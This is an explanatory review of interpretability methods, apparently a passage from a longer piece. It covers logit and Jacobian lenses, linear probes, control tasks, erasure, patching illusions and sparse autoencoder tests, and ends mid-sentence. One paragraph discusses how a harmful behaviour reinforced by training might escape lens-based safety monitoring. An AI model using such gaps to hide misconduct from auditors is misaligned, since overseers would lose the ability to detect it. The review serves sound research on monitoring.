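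The swap adds less to the line-break result than the table suggests. It exchanges the amounts c of two lens directions v, so for 46 and 66 it turns the activation h into

h + (c₆₆ − c₄₆)(v₄₆ − v₆₆)

If the activation contains almost nothing of either direction, the swap exchanges two amounts near zero and changes almost nothing, whatever the model does with its count. The model's behaviour is better evidence that it has a count, because it must have some estimate of the column to break lines in the right place. The lens can show these numbers, since they appear when someone asks the model for them. Most likely, the model keeps the count in a form that the lens does not translate into numbers.

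### A count on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) describes such a form in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. As the model reads a line, it adds up the lengths of the tokens. The possible totals lie along a curve in only a few dimensions of the residual stream, and attention heads "twist" this curve to estimate the distance to the edge of the line.

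A simplified version in two dimensions shows how this can work. Let the vector for a count of n characters be

(cos 1.8n°, sin 1.8n°)

Counts from 0 to 100 then run along half a circle. The dot product of the vectors for n and m is cos 1.8(n − m)°, which is 0.9995 for 46 and 47 and zero for 46 and 96. Two coordinates are enough for a hundred counts, but neighbouring counts have nearly the same vector.

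An attention head can detect the end of the line by rotating the curve. Attention weights depend on dot products between vectors at the current position and at earlier ones. Suppose an earlier position encodes the line width w on the same curve. If the head rotates the current count n by 1.8k°, the dot product becomes cos 1.8(n + k − w)°, which is largest when exactly k characters remain. The model can then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

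Each sparse feature covers part of the curve. In the two-dimensional version, a feature that points at 46 and needs a dot product above 0.95 is active for counts from 36 to 56, and other features cover other ranges. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* compares these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. A sparse dictionary can therefore reveal an approximate count where the Jacobian lens shows none. But the dictionary splits one continuous quantity into separate features, and someone has to work out that they belong together. Automatic labelling does not always help. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, compared position features with machine-written descriptions and found ways in which the descriptions fail.

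The Jacobian lens may show nothing here because it averages over contexts. A higher count makes a line break more likely in text of fixed width, but it seldom makes the model write "46", so we wouldn't expect the curve to line up with the directions for number words. This explanation assumes that Sonnet 4.5 counts in the same way as the older Haiku. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to count characters silently, the lens showed "forty" after a line of 40 characters, together with 39, 41 and 43. These near misses fit the explanation, because we would expect them if the model translates a point on a curve into words.

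### "Spanish" in the lens, whether or not the task uses it

A similar experiment produced the opposite mismatch. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model eight prose passages, each in an obvious but unstated language. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question.

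After the swap, the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it translated "hello" as "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The Spanish direction was active, so this swap made a real change to the activations, unlike the swap of the missing numbers. The word's presence in the lens did not mean that the model was using it for the task at hand.

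The result is limited because the researchers changed only the question's tokens, so the model could still take the language from the passage. Naming the language and answering questions about it depended on the copy of "Spanish" at the question, while continuing the text did not. Other copies may have mattered for the continuation.

The lens can also show a property that the text does not have. In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a piece of JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the lens. The researchers also took a linear probe for Python code and removed the part that lens directions could express. The remaining probe barely moved. Over four such properties, with 24 texts for each, the instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations and moved the probe by about one at most. Text that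 had the property moved the probe by three to six. For example, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The lens therefore reflected what the model was thinking about on instruction, while the probe responded to the text's actual properties.

### Where the lens finds directions that matter

For many multi-step questions, the lens does show an intermediate value that the model uses. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" as an intermediate step. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changes the answer to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated intermediate value, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

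Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate value with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate value took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. If the direction for "spider" already contained a bit of "8", swapping it could change the answer directly, without an intermediate step, but that would not explain why the swap took effect earlier.

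The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate value without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same value. The part of this direction that 25 lens directions could express accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of its variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers kept the lens directions at their original values. The lens directions thus miss most of what the model represents about an intermediate value, but on these questions the small part they express affects the answer more than the rest does.

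The lens appears to show only part of how the model calculates "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7". It shows 21, 42 and 49 in that order through the layers. For Opus 4.5, the researchers checked these locations without the lens, by adding differences between average activations. Changing the 21 altered the answer at about 71 percent of the network's depth, and changing the 42 did so at about 79 percent, the same depths at which the lens first showed them. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 did the same for 133, so later layers carry out the remaining steps on these values. The lens also shows "doubled", and swapping in "tripled" changes the answer to 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 has almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the directions that the lens reads.

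Simple relations between number words gave the worst results. When the researchers swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 cases. When they swapped number words, it changed to match in none of 48. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers without the lens directions, or may represent them in directions that do not match the number tokens. The curve found in the counting study illustrates how the second could happen.

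### Automatic and flexible computation

Gurnee and colleagues explain these differences by distinguishing two kinds of computation. Flexible computation passes a value to whatever operation the context requires, such as naming a language or finding an author who wrote in it. Automatic computation runs through a dedicated circuit, as the line-break decision seems to. They propose that only flexible computation depends on the directions the lens reads.

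To test this more broadly, they removed lens directions while Sonnet 4.5 worked on fourteen tasks. At each position, over a band of layers, they deleted the activation's component along each of the ten most active directions. They kept the directions for the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so as not to delete the word the model was about to write. They used three strengths of the treatment, which differed in how many layers it covered.

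Even the strongest version barely affected performance on five tasks: answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a given text, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Performance on seven others fell well below that of an untreated Haiku 4.5: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, multi-step reasoning (where accuracy dropped to nearly zero), translating, and writing sonnets. The other two tasks used the same set of school mathematics problems, answered either directly or with written reasoning. The model was much more robust when it wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers attribute to its no longer having to hold the intermediate steps internally.

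Another explanation is possible, because all five surviving tasks let the model choose among a few options or copy from the prompt, while the seven damaged ones make it produce its own words. MMLU and trivia questions both test knowledge, but only the trivia questions were damaged. The lens picks out directions that make a word more likely now or later, so removing them could delete words the model was going to write a few tokens ahead. The mathematics problems are evidence against this being the whole explanation, because written reasoning requires far more words than a direct answer and should therefore have been damaged more.

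The distinction is also partly circular. Gurnee and colleagues note that one could define a computation as automatic if it does not need the lens directions, and they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need them. This matters to auditors because a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might run as automatically as a line break. For this reason, and because a plan may have no one-word name, the researchers decline to call monitoring with the lens sufficient, although it revealed signs of misconduct in several of their safety audits. Auditors have good reason to investigate a suspicious word in the lens, but they can rule out little if they find none.

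### Concepts without a token of their own

The lens reads out single tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together. The readout also leaves out relations, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are connected.

Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, including ones that take several tokens. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before w would naturally come. The average activation at the end of these passages, μ(w), gives the word's direction:

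t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

Here μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λI is a small correction that keeps the inverse stable. The formula finds the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to output w from other contexts. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the answer to "German". Swapping the Jacobian-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change.

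On 126 multi-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for intermediate values of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens quickly got worse as the values got longer. But the template lens sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance. It may not help with the line-break count, because that count already has a suitable token.

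The limit also varies with the model's vocabulary. The Chinese tokens of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, include whole phrases such as "what does this mean". In Qwen 3.6 27B, the Jacobian lens shows these phrases on ambiguous sentences, for example after a line that could be prose or verse. Pushing the activations away from these phrases made the model worse at working out the context. An English vocabulary has no single token for such a phrase, so the lens could not have shown it in this form.

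### Disputes over the lens

The words a lens shows also depend on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English web text and another on Chinese, and applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses' top tokens differed on 64 to 100 percent of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. For lenses fitted on different samples of the same language, they differed on 1 to 10 percent. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens differed on 51 to 80 percent.

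This weakens one of Anthropic's conclusions. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and found the English word "big" in the lens. When they swapped the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer changed to "long". They took this as a sign that the model does some of its thinking in English, but the language of the lens's words is not enough to establish that, as He and colleagues show.

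The swap does not settle the matter either, because an English word and its Chinese translation may share a direction. He and colleagues broke the lens scores down into sparse features learned from the unembedding. Where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed, the same feature still contributed most to both top tokens in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and about 60 percent on Ministral. A swap along the English direction could therefore change something not specific to either language. The line-break experiment is less exposed to this problem, since He and colleagues found no such disagreement on control prompts whose answers were digits, which look the same in both languages.

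Another dispute concerns what the average Jacobian measures. Gurnee and colleagues prefer it to the tuned lens because it captures effects on the output, whereas the tuned lens captures correlations with it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that the two can coincide. If the activations h follow a Gaussian distribution and f is the function that the later layers compute, then

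average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h, which is purely correlational. A one-dimensional example shows how much the Gaussian assumption matters. For f(h) = h³, the average derivative is the average of 3h², and the best linear slope is the average of h⁴ divided by the average of h². If h is a standard Gaussian, both are 3. If h is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the best linear slope is 1. In real networks, the two lenses differ partly because activations are not Gaussian and partly because only the Jacobian lens takes later positions into account.

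Yan and colleagues also found that the error of the linear approximation on Qwen3-8B grows with the distance to the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues left open why the lens shows almost nothing intelligible in the first third of Claude's layers. The model may have nothing nameable there, or the lens may be unable to read it. The growing error supports the second explanation, but an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that did not use the lens supports the first. They blended the input vectors of two country names and followed the result through the layers. Early activations reflected the blend in proportion, but from about 38 percent of the way through, they settled on one country or the other. Something in the model therefore does change at the depth where the lens becomes readable, though the lens may also miss things in earlier layers.

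Results on other models are uneven. On the smallest GPT-2, a Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the plain logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and refitting it on 150 text sequences did not help. This alone does not contradict the results on Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token but the best at finding known intermediate values, on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried. The GPT-2 tests did not look for intermediate values or intervene on them. However, the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 for tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because the Jacobian lens averages over later positions.

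A lens averaged over only 25 prompts reproduced several of the Claude results on Qwen 3.6 27B, so those results are not limited to Anthropic's models. The intermediate value and the answer were less clearly separated in Qwen. On some two-step questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate value, so it is unclear whether the lens direction represented a separate step or only something the two share.

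## Regression and counting: when probes and lenses name different layers

In a model that does regression on tables and in a language model that counts words, a linear probe found the answer several layers before the logit lens did. The network may compute the answer early and later convert it into the form its output needs. But researchers train a probe to produce the answer, so the probe may do part of the computation itself.

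### A sum in TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer for tables. Given rows with known outcomes and a row whose outcome is missing, it estimates the missing value in a single run. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave it tables that follow a known formula, such as z = ab + c, and read the activations at the answer token, where the model produces its estimate of z. A linear probe recovered z very accurately at layer 5. The logit lens, which here applies the model's final output map to earlier layers, reached the true value only around layer 8. Gupta et al. conclude that TabPFN computes the answer early and spends the next layers converting it.

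Another of their results allows a different explanation. By layer 5, a probe could also read a, b, c and the product ab at the answer token. If a direction u gives ab and a direction w gives c, then

(u + w) · h = ab + c

A linear probe can therefore do the addition itself, whether or not the network has done it. It can also compute any other weighted sum of values it can read, even a useless one such as ab − 3c. Layer 5 may only be where the inputs arrive at the answer token.

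A linear probe cannot multiply, but for some inputs it can closely approximate a product. Researchers usually score such probes by R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the four-coordinate network, a and b were ±1 and a linear probe scored 0 on their product. If a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula a/2 + b/2 − 1/4 explains 6/7 of the variance of ab. With c spread over the same range, a linear probe given only a, b and c reaches an R² of 0.95 on ab + c. The range of the inputs therefore affects whether a high R² is evidence of multiplication.

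When Gupta and colleagues probed the activations of all the tokens in a row, the score for the intermediate product rose sharply at layer 6. This is better evidence of multiplication, because these tokens include the inputs from the start, so the rise cannot come from their arrival. The rise also comes one layer after the answer was supposedly complete. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so their results do not show which layers the prediction depends on. The lens supports the narrower conclusion that by about layer 8, the answer is in the form that the output map reads.

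### A count in Qwen3-8B

The gap is wider in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave it passages that mention cats 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 times, along with other animals, and asked how many cats there were. Garcia averaged the activations over all the positions that mention a cat, and separately read them at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

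| Activations | Linear probe | Logit lens at its best |
|---|---|---|
| Average over mentions | R² of 0.977 at layer 0 and 0.997 at layer 3 | 23.4% correct, layer 21 |
| Last token | R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 on | 41.6% correct, layer 26 |

R² and accuracy are different measures. A readout that was always off by one would never be correct, but its R² on these counts would still be 0.93. But the gap remains on a common scale. When Garcia rounded a layer-2 probe's estimates to the nearest whole number, 96 percent were correct on counts from 1 to 9.

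Garcia's explanation is that the model encodes the count in a direction that the unembedding does not read. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the unembedding's directions for number tokens was at most 0.032 at every layer and averaged 0.016, about what random directions give (0.013). Count directions found from differences between averages and from the main axis of variation gave 0.038 and 0.040. Garcia calls these near random too, although they are about three times the random value. For comparison, a direction for the token that the model was about to produce gave 0.115. The count direction is therefore poorly aligned with the output directions, but perhaps not quite at right angles to them.

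### Did the model count, or the procedure?

An R² of 0.977 at layer 0 is suspiciously early for a finished count. The averaging may have done some of the work. To average over the mentions, someone first has to find them and leave out the dogs, which is part of the task. The average then combines information that no single position need hold. Suppose the k-th mention of a cat holds the number k, because attention has told it how many came before. The average over n mentions is

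(1 + 2 + … + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2

and a linear probe recovers n by doubling this and subtracting 1. In that case the model has kept a running count, and the last mention does hold the total. But a much cruder signal also helps. If each position records only whether it is the first mention, the average is 1/n. This identifies n exactly, although no position holds a count. A linear probe on 1/n alone reaches an R² of 0.61 on Garcia's six counts, and a few more signals of this kind would raise it.

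Averaging avoids the most obvious leak. Adding n identical vectors would give n times that vector, so a probe could read the count even if the model had not computed it. The average of n identical vectors is the same for every n, so a probe can read the count from the average only if the positions differ in a way that depends on the count or correlates with it.

The R² scores also understate how much the predictions improve after layer 0. On these counts, raising R² from 0.977 to 0.997 cuts the typical error from 0.58, which often leads to the wrong whole number, to 0.21, which seldom does. On easy prompts, the probe's R² rose from 0.664 at layer 0 to 0.949 at its best layer. Since the averaging is the same at every layer, the model must have added something between those layers.

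The last-token result is stronger because it needs no averaging. The last token comes after the question, and the model itself computes the vector that the probe reads there at layer 2. That vector already holds enough information from the passage for a linear probe to give the count almost exactly. It still may not contain a count. An attention head outputs a weighted average, so the vector may hold several measures of how common cats are in the passage, which the probe combines into a number.

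The choice of probe also matters, because a researcher who used only a linear classifier would have placed the count much later than one who rounded a regression's output. In a separate check, a linear classifier that had to choose among nine digits was right 47.8 percent of the time at layer 2 and 100 percent at the last layer.

The lens scores low at the last token because the model itself usually answers wrongly. On the prompts where the lens peaked at 41.6 percent, the model's final output was correct 38.6 percent of the time. The lens shows the answer the model is forming, while the probe can recover a correct answer that the model could have given but often doesn't. Claude's line-breaking behaviour shows that it uses a count, but Qwen's answers are mostly wrong, so they don't show that it uses the information the probe finds.

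Garcia tried several repairs. One added a large bonus to the score of whatever digit the probe predicted, which raised accuracy from 13.7 to 98.7 percent when the model could only choose among nine digits. This confirms that the probe is accurate, but the bonus would work equally well if the probe did all the counting. Another repair retrained the unembedding's nine rows for digits, which amounts to training a new linear probe on the last layer, and reached 60.7 percent. Small trained additions to the attention weights raised accuracy in free generation from 7.2 to about 83 percent, but they change the network under study. Testing whether the original model depends on the count at layer 2 would require removing the count there, or swapping it for another, and checking whether the answer changes.

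### Control tasks

Researchers have developed several safeguards against crediting a network with a probe's work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label control and applied it to ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

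| Probe | Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes are slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech at layer 1 than at layer 2, but their selectivity is clearly better at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes at layer 1 use word identity as a shortcut, since it is easier to recover closer to the input. Differences in raw accuracy between layers can therefore reflect how easily a probe can recover word identity at each layer.

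The probe in one of the TabPFN experiments probably used a similar shortcut. Gupta and colleagues tried to read a formula's coefficients from the activations. When they fitted TabPFN separately to each formula's table, a probe trained across the fits performed poorly. The probe succeeded when they merged the tables into one and added a column identifying the formula. They suspect that the probe identified each formula by some signature and looked up its coefficients.

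Garcia ran a weaker control by training probes on shuffled counts. These probes reached an average R² of −0.04, compared with 0.99 for the real counts, so the high score is not just an effect of fitting thousands of weights to the training data. The control doesn't show whether the probe calculates the count from simpler quantities, because shuffled counts are unrelated to the prompt and even a very powerful probe could not predict them. A more informative control would use a different function of the same inputs that the network does not need to compute. If ab − 3c is as easy to read at TabPFN's layer 5 as ab + c, the probe's success with ab + c is no evidence that the network has computed the answer.

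### Decodable properties that a task cannot use

Even a selective probe may find a property that the network does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe on a network trained on this set still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for a probe on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

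Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When training started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, above the 50 percent expected by chance and still almost equal. In an artificial task, the networks compared only the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less information about the "c".

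This method works only if researchers can build a version of the task in which the property is useless, and they cannot do this when the property is a count that is itself the answer.

### Erasing a property

The most direct of these safeguards is to remove the property from the model's vectors and see how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT to predict words from the edited vectors.

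A probe on BERT's final vectors could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common label. Erasing this information did not hurt word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Erasing broad word classes such as noun and verb lowered it to 61.9 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property affected word prediction. The tests covered only the final vectors, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

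The procedure can also remove much more than its target. To erase grammatical relations such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7 percent, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12 percent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and random removal did more damage than the targeted erasure for two of three properties.

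They then used more precise methods, one of which removes a single direction per label, computed from the average vectors. Erasing grammatical relations this way removed 41 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 percent, while removing 41 random directions had almost no effect. BERT therefore does use these relations, but the effect is about 15 points instead of 87. With LEACE, another precise method, the effect was 7 points.

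All of these methods erase only what a linear probe can read. The four-coordinate network has no linear information about the product ab to erase before the multiplying layer. Erasure therefore tests whether later layers use a value in a particular form, but it cannot show which layer produced that value.

### The layers where a change has an effect

Several recent studies compare the layers where a value can be read with the layers where changing it affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* makes this comparison at the summary token, the position a vision transformer uses to output its count of objects. A linear probe read the count from this token in the middle layers with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing the token's vector with one from an image with a different count changed the prediction only when done in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that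 attention is still writing information from the image into this position, which would override an earlier replacement.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 28-layer language model that chooses moves on a game board. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the vector at the answer position from the model's run on one board into its run on the other. At layer 25, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a transplant and 12 with a vector from an unrelated board. The same transplant at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. The researchers conclude that the model works out the move from the board in its late layers. However, the original board was still available at earlier positions, so the model could have overwritten the transplanted information. The result shows when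 the vector at the answer position starts to determine the move, but some of the work on the move may have happened earlier at other positions.

The bracket-matching networks allow a more precise answer because they have only two layers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* corrupted the input and then restored the correct activations at a single stage each time. Restoring them before the second layer's attention did not help, but restoring them after it repaired the prediction completely.

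The same study also shows that a failed erasure doesn't prove the erased information was unused. The directions for nesting depth had seemed irrelevant when the researchers erased them. But when they changed the vectors from which attention computes its weights, they found that those directions helped select the attention link to the matching bracket. The network apparently used information it could do without.

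### Why removing a component can understate its role

If removing a component barely changes a network's output, the component may still matter, because later parts of the network can compensate. The best-known case concerns the smallest version of GPT-2 and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified a few attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled these heads, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads that contribute little in a normal run had started to copy the name.

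McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing for whole layers in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how a 7-billion-parameter language model recalls facts. They measured each attention layer's contribution by passing its output through the unembedding, then compared this with the effect of disabling the layer. The two measures often disagreed. After they disabled one attention layer, a later one contributed more, and late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could have explained such redundancy.

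In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda disabled individual heads on ordinary text and found that compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Some of it came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual-stream vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains, which restores part of the answer's score without any backup component.

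Researchers can also prevent compensation by holding later components at their values from the normal run, so that the remaining effect is the disabled component's direct contribution. The right measurement depends on what "where" means. Holding later components fixed is better for finding which component normally writes the answer, because compensation hides that component's contribution. Compensation should be allowed when testing whether the output would change without the component, and a small effect is then the correct result.

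### Why a successful patch can mislead

A successful intervention can point to the wrong place too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that replacing an activation's component along a single direction can open a path that the network does not normally use. A network with three hidden numbers is enough to see how. From an input x it computes

h = (x, 0, x)

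output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third does the work. Now take another input, x′, and transplant the component along the direction (1, 1, 0). This adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two numbers, so the output becomes

2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The patch changes the answer exactly as if this direction carried the input to the output, but it doesn't change the number that actually carries it. Instead, it uses the idle first number to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

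Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. They proposed testing a direction by removing the part that cannot affect later computation and patching again. If the network really uses the direction, the patch should still work. In the example, the removal leaves (0, 1, 0), along which every input has the value zero, so the patch now does nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, and showed that it also covers explanations most researchers would accept. They argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about how often the problem occurs and what to call it, not about the arithmetic of the example. Transplanting a position's entire vector or cache, as in the filler-token experiments, avoids artificial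 mixtures within that position but is less precise than transplanting a single direction.

The problem may affect another result from 2026. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined how Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images, distinguishes navigation problems from logic problems. A probe on the full activations was perfectly accurate at all 36 layers, so its accuracy could not single out a layer. Interventions did single out layer 8, where pushing the activations along one direction had a far larger effect than pushing them equally hard along any of 100 random directions. Yet that direction distinguished the two kinds of problem with only 54 percent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 percent. The researchers present this as a case in which the most influential direction is not the most readable one. But the direction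 could also be dormant, since it hardly distinguishes the tasks in normal runs and has a strong effect when pushed. Deciding between these explanations would require checking how much the activations vary along the direction in normal runs, and whether the output changes when the direction is set only to values that occur in those runs.

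## Synthetic data with known features: how much a sparse dictionary recovers

Researchers train a probe to detect a quantity they chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns features without being given such a quantity, so it is useful when researchers don't know what a network is computing. But those features may depend more on how the autoencoder was trained than on the network, and the true features of a real network aren't known, so researchers can't check against them. They can instead test the method on artificial activations built from features they chose.

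### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They trained four leading designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations. The designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on every input, BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each dictionary had 3,200 features with 20 active at a time, to match the data.

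The researchers measured recovery by the cosine between each true feature and the nearest direction in the dictionary. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

Real networks seem to have a few common features and many rare ones, so a second dataset included features that occurred once in 16 inputs and others that occurred once in about 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

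### Explained variance without the right features

Explained variance is the R² of a dictionary's reconstruction, and a small example shows how it can be high when recovery is low. Take ten features at right angles to each other, each with strength 1 when active. One is active on half of all inputs, and the other nine are each active on one input in a hundred, independently. A feature that is active with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, which is 0.25 for the common one and 0.0099 for each rare one. A dictionary that contains only the common feature therefore explains

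0.25 / (0.25 + 9 × 0.0099) = 74 percent

of the variance, and it has recovered one feature in ten.

The second synthetic dataset has the same imbalance. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of the times a feature is active. A dictionary that recovers only those features can explain roughly half the variance.

Every feature was equally common in the first dataset, so unequal frequencies cannot explain the result there. The large number of directions helps. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector. Subtracting that component removes 0.35², or 12 percent, of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves 0.88²⁰, or about 8 percent, of the original squared length. An exhaustive search could thus explain over 90 percent of the variance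 with directions unrelated to the true features. A sparse autoencoder does worse because it has to choose all its features in one step.

The test is hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 on every inactive feature, and dozens of inactive features look as strong as the active ones. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, 160 active random features would produce interference of only about 0.26. The 7 to 9 percent recovery may therefore not apply to real models, although Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations between real features to make recovery harder. Still, TopK's success on the first dataset shows that the features could be recovered. On the second dataset, a dictionary that found 43 percent of the features explained the same share of the variance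 as those that found 7 to 9 percent.

### Random baselines on real activations

Researchers have to use indirect tests to judge a dictionary trained on activations from a real model. Korznikov and colleagues checked how much these tests depend on learned features by training dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values. One version fixed the feature directions, and another fixed the weights that determine when a feature is active. A looser version let the directions move during training but required each to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features.

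In the interpretability test, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most. A second copy of the model uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary dictionaries scored 0.90 and the best of the restricted ones 0.87. Sparse probing looks for the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Ordinary dictionaries scored 0.72 on this test and restricted ones 0.69. In causal editing, the researchers move some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. Ordinary dictionaries scored 0.72 and restricted ones 0.73.

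The closest matches came mostly from the looser version, which is less random than it sounds. If r is the starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the direction

0.8r + 0.6f

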